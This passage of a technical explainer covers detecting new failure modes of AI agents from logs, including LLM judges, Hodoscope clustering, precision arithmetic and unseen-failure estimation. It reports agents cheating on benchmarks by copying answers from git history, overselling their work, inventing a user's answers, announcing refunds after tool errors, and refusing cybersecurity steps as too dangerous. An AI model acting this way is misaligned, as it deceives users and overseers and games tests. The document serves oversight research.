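WildChat works less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, including lying about tools, as in the rest. They attribute this to WildChat's short conversations, which contain little such work. Outsiders also lack the models' chain of thought. Williams and colleagues found that the average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold without it, though this could be due to chance. Some categories depend on it more, such as concealed uncertainty, for which Sheahan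 and Carroll report errors about three times as large without it.

### Other tools and their discoveries

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute with CAISI, METR and others, recommends first giving the language model that reads the logs a broad request, such as to identify any errors, and narrowing it later. In the guide's example, models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and researchers who read some of the low-scoring runs themselves noticed that agents were refusing steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, so the researchers wrote a judge with four categories of refusal.

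*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* followed the same order with 8,600 real coding sessions. People read sessions and chose two patterns, and a judge then counted them. One pattern was overselling, in which an agent makes its work appear more complete or better tested than it is. The judge found severe cases in 1.8% of the sessions from a public collection. In one, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool that returned empty answers. The agent invented the answers and saved them as the user's decisions, which baffled the user, who had never seen the questions. This resembles the retailer's failure, since the agent presented an empty tool result as a success.

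The research lab Transluce has the model do more of the discovery work. Its *Docent Agent* describes a procedure in which a judge names the main failures in each run, and the software clusters them and divides the clusters until each category is specific enough for a developer to act on. In one published result, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to a description of Transluce's work on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which occurred in 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. The diagnosis is useful, but counting time-outs would have found the same difference without a judge.

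The clearest measurements of discovery come from a tool that leaves the verdict to people. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, split agents' runs into single actions and have a language model summarize the purpose of each. They embed the summaries, project them onto a plane and compare groups, such as different models working on the same tasks. For group g at point p, the score is:

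Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_g′(p)

Here f_g is the density of the group's actions, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over all the other groups. Actions with a high value are much more common in this group than elsewhere, and a person then reads a few of them.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, one model stood out for its use of commands that inspect a project's history. The original code was still stored in that history, and the model had been copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, that model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four others lost about 12 points each.

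Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer has to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misconduct. The table compares their reading order with a random one.

| Test | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 (new flaw) | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench (known flaw) | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench (known cheating) | 4 | 91 |

The new flaw was the easiest to find, and a patient person reading logs at random would soon have come across it. The method also needs a comparison group in which the misconduct is less common. If every model had copied the old code equally often, there would have been no difference between groups. All three are benchmarks, in which many agents attempt the same tasks, so groups are easier to compare than in a deployment log.

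### What a judge may overlook or invent

The main objection to open-ended judging is that a judge has its own idea of normal conduct, which comes from its training and instructions. Zhong and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where some agents searched a project's history for the correct repair and copied it. When they showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognized the cheating only after they gave it a report of the problem. This kind of mistake matters most here because open-ended judging is meant to find failures without being given a description of them. However, this is a single example, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that future judges will make the same mistake.

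*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) offers a possible reason, arguing that emerging failures are often absent from models' training data. It gives this as one reason for labelling failures by hand, but does not measure the effect. Judges can also detect that something is wrong without identifying what. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that labelled whole debates between agents could sometimes identify broad categories of failure, but struggled to identify finer ones, attribute a failure to a particular turn, or judge whether a later reply had repaired it. A new failure mode may differ from a familiar one only in such details.

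Judges also sometimes claim to have found content that is clearly not in the transcript, according to Dubois and colleagues. The usual remedy is to require evidence, such as quotations (OpenAI) or message numbers (CAISI). A program can then check that a quoted passage exists, and a person can read it in context. The judge can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real quotation. Evidence can also get lost when software summarizes in several stages. Transluce cautions that each step of a Docent report can cite only the items passed directly into it, and advises users to verify the report's claims.

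Another remedy is to have a different model or a person review the verdict. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Claude Opus 5 was the judge. For each severe failure, GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best case that it had not happened and decided whether to overturn the verdict. People examined the disagreements. CAISI averages the confidence of three models, and NIST says that people validated every case of successful cheating it reported.

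This only works if the reviewers are independent of the judge. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge, an OpenAI model, may have been "marking its own homework" when it compared models from several companies. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.971). But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check could not rule out a bias that both judges share.

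Expert labels, such as those in Sheahan's test, can reveal missed failures as well as false alarms, at least for failures that the experts recognize. Quotations and second opinions help much less with missed failures, because they apply only to sessions the judge has flagged. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that people also read a sample of the sessions that the judge passed. This works for common failures but is unlikely to catch rare ones. If the judge missed all 50 of the retailer's false refunds, a random sample of 1,000 passed sessions would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them.

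Comparing groups can reveal what a judge should look for. When Zhong and colleagues added descriptions of misconduct found with Hodoscope to the instructions of weaker judges, the judges' AUROC rose by up to 6.5 percentage points. The judges were then looking for misconduct that was already known.

### Whether this is anomaly detection

A language model judge that is asked what went wrong compares a session with a standard of good conduct. It does not estimate how often something happens in the operator's log, so this is not strictly anomaly detection. The judge can therefore flag a common failure, such as sycophantic advice, and pass something unusual but harmless, such as a question in Welsh verse.

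The search for a worsening mood doesn't meet the strict definition either. It measures a departure from the start of the conversation, but the operator chose the signal in advance, so it monitors a symptom that many different failures can cause.

Anomaly detection begins when the operator compares the judge's diagnoses with a baseline, such as diagnoses from before an update or from another model. Hodoscope compares actions instead, looking for groups of actions that depart from a baseline. Its developers distinguish this from searching for actions that are rare overall.

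The two approaches are worth combining because a detector of rare sessions misses common failures, while a judge misses failures that it classifies as normal. The retailer could ask a judge an open question about every session in which a tool returned an error, cluster the answers, and compare the clusters from before and after the update. If the judge recognized the contradiction between the error and the announced refund, the cluster of such sessions would grow from almost nothing to about 50 a month, even if none of those customers had complained.

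## From a flagged session to a confirmed new failure mode

Detectors, cluster comparisons and judges all leave the retailer with a list of suspicious sessions, and nothing will be wrong with most of them. The precision of the list depends on the prevalence π, the recall r and the false positive rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the retailer's detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 40 of the 50 false refunds, along with about 10,000 of the 999,950 other sessions, so its precision is 0.4%. At two minutes a session, one person would need about 335 hours to read them all. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 0.5%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would increase it to 3.8%.

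The retailer can also add a second check, such as a language model that reads each flagged session. If this check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the remaining list contains 36 false refunds and about 100 false alarms. Precision rises to 26%, and reading the list takes less than five hours.

### When two checks make the same mistakes

The 26% figure assumes that the two checks err independently, so that the judge is no more likely to flag a sound session the detector has flagged than any other sound session. This may well be wrong, because the same sound session can mislead both checks. Suppose the refund tool returns an error, and the agent gives the customer store credit instead and then announces the refund. The detector flags the session because an error rarely precedes such an announcement, and a judge that overlooks the credit flags it too.

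If the false alarms of two checks have a correlation ρ, the share of sound sessions that both flag is:

f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂))

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations between language models picking the better of two answers. The table applies their figures to the retailer's two checks. It keeps the number of real failures that pass both checks at 36, because that number stays between 35 and 40 however the misses overlap.

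| Correlation of errors | Pair of judges in which it was found | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (independent errors) | 100 | 26% |
| 0.07 | A leading commercial model and a small open model | 790 | 4.3% |
| 0.21 | Average pair in a set of ten judges built on small open models | 2,180 | 1.6% |
| 0.56 | Average pair among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 5,640 | 0.6% |

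The correlations may not carry over to reading logs, because choosing between two answers is a different task and the three commercial models erred on about 8% of the pairs, not 1%. Hossain and colleagues also report that these models made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. If that ratio held for the retailer instead, about 770 false alarms would remain and precision would be 4.5%, still far below 26%.

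Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. The ten judges in the table gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine was worth about two, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Independent errors would have produced almost no such items. Adding a different type of model may not fix this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for judging, and found that their errors were correlated and that chaining them brought only small gains.

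It is less clear whether the second judge should come from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. Hossain and colleagues, however, found almost the same correlation within one developer's models (0.40) as across developers (0.42). Pairing a strong model with a small open one reduced the overlap most, but the small model makes many more errors.

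The retailer can watch for shared errors without labelling anything. If the judge flags about 1% of randomly chosen sessions, it should keep roughly 136 of the detector's 10,040 sessions. If it keeps 2,000, either the two checks share errors or failures are much more common than expected, and reading 50 of the 2,000 will show which explanation is right.

### Objections from intrusion detection

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small network that records 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught both intrusions could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 events. With one false alarm per 1,000 events, only 2% of its alarms would be real. The published anomaly detectors that Axelsson compared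 had false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

The retailer's failure is slightly more common, at one in 20,000 sessions. Even so, for half of its flags to be real at a recall of 80%, the detector can flag at most one failure-free session in 25,000. Axelsson doubts that even half would be enough. Studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is false half the time, although nobody had run such experiments in computer security at the time.

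A search for new failure modes does not need a standard this strict. A security officer has to deal with every intrusion, but a reviewer needs only a few examples to learn that a failure mode exists. A random sample of 200 of the detector's 10,040 flagged sessions has a 55% chance of including at least one false refund. If the second check's errors are independent, a random sample of just ten of the sessions still flagged after it has a 96% chance.

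An anomaly detector flags unusual network traffic, but the person on duty needs to know whether the traffic is malicious. Sommer and Paxson (2010) call this the semantic gap in *Outside the Closed World*. They also argue that errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in the fields where machine learning had succeeded. A bad product recommendation does a shop almost no harm, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed attack can do serious damage.

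The cost of reading the list is hard to weigh against the cost of failures that nobody has found yet. The retailer's 50 false refunds, at 40 euros each, cost 2,000 euros a month, and 335 hours of reading would probably cost several times that. But the next failure could expose customers' card details.

Language models used as judges to read logs narrow the semantic gap. A detector gives a session a score of 0.71, while a judge can report that the agent announced a payment after the tool returned an error, which a reviewer can verify in seconds. Having a model read the logs also costs much less than having people read them. But the base rate stays the same, and a judge with a 1% false positive rate would raise 10,000 false alarms if it read all million sessions, as many as the detector. A judge can also explain a false alarm convincingly, so that it takes longer to reject. Some questions depend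 on the operator's rules, such as whether the agent may offer ten euros of credit without approval, and a judge can't settle these from the session alone.

### Ten steps from the list to a failure mode

The steps below combine ordinary debugging practice with advice from *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026), a practitioner's article on clustering logs. Their order is based on judgment, not experiments.

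| Step | Usual mistake | Sign of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the review budget | Fixing a score threshold first | Unread sessions pile up, or reviewers close cases within seconds |
| 2. Merge duplicates | Grouping by subject instead of by fault | One group holds both paid and unpaid refunds |
| 3. Read a sample | Reading only the highest scores | Random sessions from the group don't fit its description |
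| 4. Find the cause | Blaming the latest change | The failure also occurs in sessions from before the change |
| 5. Reproduce the failure | Giving up after a few attempts | The case file says "could not reproduce" but gives no number of attempts |
| 6. Compare with known failure modes | Comparing names instead of behaviour | Two entries on the list lead to the same repair |
| 7. Have a second person decide whether it is new | Showing them the first verdict | Agreement drops when the second person works without it |
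| 8. Name it | Choosing a broad or speculative name | Sessions with little in common collect under it |
| 9. Write a monitor | Copying the wording of the examples | Alerts stop after an update but complaints continue |
| 10. Estimate prevalence | Reporting the number of flagged sessions | The estimate moves with the threshold |

The retailer should start with the reviewers' available time because it limits how many sessions are worth listing. Two reviewers with five hours a week each can read 300 sessions, so the retailer should rank the sessions and take roughly the top 300, whatever their scores.

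To merge duplicates, Prakash clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without requiring their number in advance. People then combine the clusters that show the same failure. Prakash also advises treating very small clusters as noise. That is reasonable for tracking established risks, but a new failure starts out as a very small cluster. In Prakash's example, a cluster needs at least ten members. With 36 false refunds a month passing both checks, the retailer would wait more than a week for the tenth. The retailer should keep small groups and single sessions in a separate list and read some of them.

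The number of sessions a reviewer needs to read in a group depends on how mixed the group is. If a fifth of the sessions contain the failure, a reviewer who reads five at random has a 33% chance of seeing no example of it, and one who reads ten has an 11% chance. Reviewers need the tool results as well as the conversation.

The next step is to compare the failures with similar sessions that went well. Suppose that in every false refund the tool's error message began with the words "Refund request received", while only about half of the honest errors began that way. The agent may be misreading the message as a confirmation, but the logs show only that the wording and the failure occur together. Wang and colleagues conclude from their survey that claims drawn from agent logs need supporting evidence and a way to validate them.

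To test whether the wording causes the failure, the retailer can replay the conversations with a simulated refund tool that returns the suspect message in half of the runs and a plain "Refund failed" in the other half. The retailer needs many runs because the model's replies vary. If 1,000 errors a month have the suspect wording and 50 of them lead to a false refund, each replay with that wording has about a 5% chance of failing. Ten such replays have a 60% chance of showing no failures, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the failures disappear with the plain message, the wording is a cause and replacing it is a fix.

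Whether the failure is new depends on how broad the existing categories are. The retailer's list might already include "claims to have checked the stock without calling the stock tool", which is also a false claim about an action. A practical test is whether the existing monitor and repair would cover the new case. Here they would not, because the stock monitor looks for a missing call, and the agent did call the refund tool. A search of outside incident databases can show whether other companies have seen the same failure.

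This judgment is loose enough to need a second person, who should decide without seeing the first verdict. Prakash recommends measuring reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 findings, each calls ten of them new, and they agree on 90. Chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44. Both reviewers called five findings new, out of the 15 that at least one of them did. With a result like that, the retailer should define "new" more precisely before adding anything to its list.

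A useful name describes the behaviour and when it occurs, such as "announces refund after refund-tool error". "Hallucination" would be too broad, and "misread error message" would be wrong if the behaviour turned out to have another cause. Prakash suggests letting a language model draft names, having people check them against real sessions, and storing some of those sessions with each name.

The retailer also tests the monitor on the stored sessions, together with sound sessions that look similar, such as those in which a second attempt at the refund succeeded. Once the monitor works, it gives a first count of the failure, which the retailer has to correct for false alarms and misses. Suppose it flags 60 sessions in a month and reviewers confirm 45. The refund tool returned errors in 1,940 other sessions. The reviewers read a random 400 of these and find one more false refund, which suggests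 about five among the 1,940. The estimate is then 50 a month, or 0.005%. Its 95% interval is wide, roughly 46 to 70, because the estimate of misses relies on a single case.

### Letting reviewers' verdicts reorder the queue

Reviewers dismiss most of what they read, and a program can use those verdicts to rank the remaining sessions better. The method is known as active anomaly discovery. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, applied it to the isolation forest, whose random cuts divide the data into many overlapping regions. They give each region v a weight w and score a session by adding up the weights of the regions that contain it:

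s(x) = Σᵥ wᵥ zᵥ(x)

Here zᵥ(x) is 1 if session x lies in region v and 0 otherwise. All weights start equal, which reproduces the ordinary isolation forest. A reviewer then labels the top-ranked session as a true anomaly or a false alarm. The program adjusts the weights so that confirmed anomalies score above a cut-off and dismissed sessions score below it, with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. It then ranks the sessions again, and the reviewer labels the one now at the top.

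In tests on eight public datasets, this method sometimes found twice as many true anomalies as the plain isolation forest for the same number of labels, and never did worse. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) reports gains of up to 250% with a related method. Both studies took the labels from the datasets, so the simulated reviewer was always right. True anomalies also made up between 0.9% and about 7% of the data, compared with 0.005% for the false refunds, so the retailer's reviewers might label hundreds of sessions before finding a real failure to learn from.

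Real reviewers also disagree. *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026) describes a system that ranks alerts from a telescope survey and retrains on experts' reactions. Its developers illustrated the effect of this feedback with eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. No other class had both enough reactions and a consistent label of "ordinary" from all the experts. *SNAD* (2026), about another astronomy project, says that what counts as an anomaly depends on the expert and the task. At the shop, the payments team might dismiss a rude reply that customer service would confirm as a failure.

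The more serious problem when searching for new failures is that the method is designed to find as many anomalies as possible, rather than as many kinds of anomaly. The 250% gain came from a thyroid disease dataset in which all the anomalies belonged to one class. When Das, Islam and colleagues confirmed anomalies from only one class in data that contained several, their program ranked that class higher. If the retailer's reviewers confirm a few false refunds, the queue may fill with more of them, which the new monitor already catches.

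Dismissals can also push real failures down the queue. If reviewers keep dismissing harmless conversations in Welsh, the program lowers the weights of the regions that contain them. This saves time, but sessions in which an agent misunderstands refund requests in Welsh would move down the queue too. Das, Wong and colleagues warn that setting one of their parameters too high makes the program concentrate on regions where it has already found anomalies and discourages exploration.

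Studies of detectors trained directly on labelled anomalies show how large the loss can be. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on labelled anomalies. The labels improved detection of some kinds of anomaly and worsened it for others. In an image test in *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a classifier trained on only some of the kinds of anomaly had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.98 for a detector that had not used those labels. Reweighting a forest may cause a smaller loss, because the regions stay the same and the penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. However, neither study of reweighting measured how well it finds kinds of anomaly that the reviewer has never confirmed.

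The retailer can limit this risk by choosing dissimilar sessions for review. Das, Islam and colleagues had their program pick three dissimilar sessions from the ten highest-ranked, instead of the top three. On most datasets, the reviewer saw more kinds of anomaly, and the total number found stayed about the same. The retailer can also remove sessions that a monitor already catches before ranking the rest, so that known failures don't take up places in the queue.

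The retailer should also keep the original ranking running. Of the 300 sessions its reviewers read each week, 200 could come from the adjusted ranking, 50 from the original one and 50 from a random draw. If reviewers keep confirming failures in sessions from the last two groups that the adjusted ranking had placed near the bottom, their verdicts have narrowed the search too far, and the retailer should reset the weights.

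## Testing whether a detector finds failures nobody has labelled

The retailer knows of about 50 false refunds a month, so it can work out what share of them its detector flags. It can't do this for unknown failures, because it doesn't know how many there are. A detector that found six new failure modes this year has a recall of 100% if there were six in total, and 10% if there were sixty.

Operators have to test the detector on substitutes for unknown failures. They can hide a known failure type from it, plant artificial failures, replay old logs, or compare its findings with those of another channel, such as user reports. How much such a test proves depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the real ones.

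### Hiding a known failure type

Developers hide a failure type by keeping it out of every step of building the detector, including tuning, and then check whether the detector finds it. In the "hard setting" of *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022), the detector gets examples from one class of anomaly and is tested only on other classes. *A Classifier-Based Approach to Multi-Class Anomaly Detection for Astronomical Transients* (2024) kept five rare classes of event from its model until the final evaluation. The model's developers also avoided using physical knowledge of those classes, because a detector designed around them might do worse on other rare events.

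Results can look much too good when a detector is tested only on the classes of anomaly it was trained on. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on some classes of anomaly and gradually raised the share of test anomalies that came from hidden classes. In one setting, the known anomalies were far from normal data and the hidden ones were close to it. Detectors designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies performed best when the test contained only known classes. As hidden classes were added, their performance dropped sharply and fell below that of general-purpose classifiers. On one dataset, the detector DevNet gave known anomalies high scores and hidden ones scores near zero. Detectors that model only normal data were more stable, but they usually did no better than ordinary unsupervised methods.

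Suppose the retailer has a list of 30 failure types. For each type, it could remove the type from the labels and the judge's instructions, reset the thresholds without it, run the whole search again, and record whether reviewers would have reached an example. If the search finds 24 of the 30, its recall for failure types is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. Sessions containing the removed type should stay in the baseline if they were there originally, since a real unknown failure may be in the baseline too. The retailer can't remove a failure from what a language model learned in training, so the test is weaker for judges than for detectors fitted only to the retailer's own data.

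The 80% is probably too high, because somebody has already noticed all 30 types on the list, and failures that are still unknown are likely to be harder to see. Ruff and colleagues add that benchmarks often label a whole class of data as anomalous, which may make the anomalies more alike than real ones are.

A very simple rule should be run on the same test for comparison. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes one that counts how many of a record's measurements fall in the lowest or highest 5% of past values, and notes that such basic methods can produce seemingly convincing results. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always picks the last step of a failed run as the cause matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. On failures where replaying the run could confirm the decisive step, the rule's accuracy was close to chance. It had matched the labels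 because of how people wrote them, and a detector can score well for the same reason.

### Planting failures and replaying old logs

A tester can plant failures of a kind that nobody has noticed in use. The retailer could copy 50 sessions with paid refunds, replace the tool's success message with an error, and put the copies into a test log. If the detector flags 40 of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The retailer also knows exactly where each planted failure begins. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* uses known starting points to measure how soon a monitor raises an alarm. It compares 11 monitors at the same rate of false alarms, which is necessary because any detector can raise its recall by flagging more sessions.

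But somebody has to imagine a failure before planting it, and the edit can leave marks that real failures don't have, such as a success code next to an error message. The same study also reports results on nine collections of real runs, where coverage of some kinds of failure was poor. Planted failures are only a first test of a detector, although missing them does show a definite weakness.

Old logs contain natural failures that people recognized later. To test the detector on them, the retailer would restore the detector, the judge and the list of failures as they stood on the day of the update. It would then feed in the sessions day by day and note when the first false refund reached a reviewer. If this happened on day 9 and staff had recognized the problem on day 21, the detector would have flagged it 12 days earlier. The retailer should also count the false leads its reviewers would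 have followed by day 9, since a detector can flag a real failure early just by flagging many sessions. The audit in which OpenAI found calculator hacking was a replay of this kind, though with simulated replies.

People who run a replay know which failure they are looking for and can adjust settings until it appears. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and tests before seeing the results, limits this. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They replaced the forecasts on 20 April after improving the simulation, and did not look at the outcomes until 21 April. They later corrected errors in the analysis, which raised the p-value of a comparison with OpenAI's older test prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. Because they had registered the plan, readers can see both values and judge the change.

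### The threshold OpenAI set in advance

A search that finds nothing new is informative only if it would have found something. Williams and colleagues therefore stated beforehand how common a new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 would have to be for them to rule it out. They made two assumptions and one choice:

- The audit finds every new type that appears at least 10 times in the sample.
- There are at most 10 new types.
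- The overall chance that a type above the threshold appears fewer than 10 times, and so escapes, should be at most 5%.

As in a Bonferroni correction, sharing the 5% among 10 types leaves 0.5% for each. If K is the number of times a type appears among N sampled turns, the threshold θ is the prevalence at which:

P(K < 10) = Σₖ₌₀⁹ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

For a rare event in a large sample, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected count λ = Nθ:

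P(K < 10) ≈ e^(−λ) Σₖ₌₀⁹ λᵏ / k!

The required expected count is 20, because the actual count would then fall below 10 in 0.5% of samples, compared with 7% for an expected count of 15 and about 46% for an expected count of 10. With about 700,000 sampled turns, the threshold is 20 / 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

False refunds occur in 0.00005 of sessions, so a sample needs 400,000 sessions, about 12 days of traffic, to contain 20 of them on average. A sample of about 60,000 sessions, less than two days of traffic, has a 95% chance of containing at least one, since (1 − 0.00005)ⁿ = 0.05 when n is about 60,000. But one example is enough only if the reviewer or the judge recognizes it.

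The table shows how the threshold for 700,000 turns changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected count needed | Threshold per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| As preregistered | 20 | 2.9 |
| Up to 100 new types instead of 10 | 24 | 3.4 |
| The audit needs 50 examples instead of 10 | 70 | 10 |
| The audit recognizes one example in ten, and still needs ten recognized examples | 200 | 29 |
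| The audit treats the behaviour as normal | No number is enough | None |

The audit's recall matters far more than the number of types, which has little effect. The 5% accounts only for bad luck in sampling, not for failures that are in the sample but that the audit overlooks. If the audit had a 90% chance of finding each type that appears ten times, and there were ten such types, it would miss at least one of them 65% of the time.

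Even establishing a recall of 90% would take at least 29 successes in a row. An audit with that recall would find 29 out of 29 hidden types about 5% of the time, so a shorter run would not rule out a lower recall with 95% confidence. OpenAI's audit has one success, the discovery of calculator hacking.

Even if the audit had perfect recall and there were at most ten new types, Williams and colleagues can be 95% confident only that no new type occurred more than 2.9 times per 100,000 turns in the traffic they sampled between 12 and 26 March 2026. A type just below that rate could still occur about 2,900 times in 100 million turns.

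### Estimating how much is still undiscovered

Two channels that search for the same failures can provide an estimate of how many both have missed. Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions software faults as another use. With n₁ items in the first catch, n₂ in the second and n₁₂ in both, the estimated total is:

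N = n₁n₂ / n₁₂

Suppose the retailer's detector finds 30 failure types in a year and users report 20, with 12 in common. The detector found 12 of the 20 types that users reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all types, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The detector and users together found 38 different types, which would leave 12 unseen. Because these counts are small, a standard 95% interval for the total is wide, running from the 38 already known to about 61.

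The estimate assumes that the channels are independent and that all types are equally easy to find. Suppose there are another 50 types that leave ordinary-looking logs and satisfied customers. Neither channel finds any of them, so the three counts stay the same and the estimate is still 50, although the true total is 100 and 62 types are unseen. The estimate is also too low, though by less, when some types are just harder for both channels to find, because both tend to find the conspicuous types and this increases the overlap. A detector that looks for annoyed users would miss many of the same types as user reports. Comparing the retailer's accounts with what its agent promised would be a more independent second channel.

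The estimate can also be too high if the detector mostly finds failures that users overlook, which makes the overlap small, or if staff fail to notice that a complaint and a flagged session show the same failure. Missing two of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 50 to 60. What counts as a find also matters, since *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) points out that establishing a systematic failure takes several reports of the same problem.

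Some capture-recapture models allow for some bugs being easier to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies them to bug reports from crowds of testers. In its example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, 7 of which appear only once, and the model predicts 24 in total. Such models reduce the bias that comes from treating all bugs as equally easy to find, but they can't count bugs that have no chance of appearing in any batch.

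For deciding whether to release or keep testing, the chance that the next session contains an undiscovered failure type may matter more than the number of such types. The Good–Turing method estimates this chance as s/n, where n is the number of sessions examined and s is the number of failure types seen exactly once. Many types seen only once suggest that many more remain undiscovered. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tested the estimate on an artificial population of 20 equally common bugs. After 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true value of 27.7%.

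A developer who checks such an estimate every day and stops the first time it looks low enough will too often stop too early. Li, Hays and colleagues constructed an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it (*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, 2026). They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had identified failures that they grouped into 538 types. The bound fell below 10% after an average of 3,045 sessions.

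That is a much weaker assurance than OpenAI's threshold seems to offer, but it covers all unseen failures together rather than each type separately, as OpenAI's does. The bound also depends on how finely the categories divide the failures. About 15% of the sessions, or roughly 750, contained a failure, and these were sorted into 538 types, so most failures looked new. Broader categories would have lowered the bound sooner.

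Li and colleagues also describe a version of their method that does not assume a perfect judge. A judge labels every session, and a trusted reviewer checks a random share, including sessions that the judge passed. The method uses these checks to correct the bound for the judge's errors. This cut the number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions needed to 8,943. The guarantee requires that every real failure has some chance of being checked and that the reviewer recognizes the failures they check.

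### Failures too rare for any sample

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. The retailer would need 30 million conversations, or two and a half years of traffic, for a 95% chance.

If the operator can already define the failure, importance sampling can estimate its probability with far fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

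p̂ = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the sampled replies, p and q are their probabilities under the original and the altered model, and h is 1 if a judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model generates 1,000 replies, 200 of them harmful, and each harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is (200 / 2,000) / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would probably have contained no harmful replies.

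Angell and colleagues showed that sampling each prompt only a few times can miss failures. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them on a single try. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had complied at least once with 74%. Their weighted estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from direct sampling.

The method can fail if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the original does produce. Most samples will then contain no replies of that kind, and their estimates will be too low. If a sample does include one, that reply gets a very large weight and the estimate jumps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample only from the original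 model, repeatedly shifting effort towards unfinished replies that seem more likely to end in the failure.

These methods measure a failure that somebody has already described, because the formula needs a judge that can recognize it. The retailer could use them to estimate how often a given conversation leads to a false refund, but they wouldn't have discovered false refunds. Angell and colleagues' method also needs the probabilities that both models assign to each reply, which a company that rents its model may be unable to get. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability, so a single shocking transcript is little evidence of how common the failure is.

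Li and colleagues point out that if a failure can be too rare to detect and its damage has no upper bound, its expected damage has no upper bound either, whatever sampling method is used. The retailer can still limit the damage directly, for instance by capping the refund tool's daily payouts.

### What a claim of discovery should report

Anyone who claims that a detector finds new kinds of failure should report:

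- which failure types the developers kept out of all training, tuning and instructions, and how many of them the detector found
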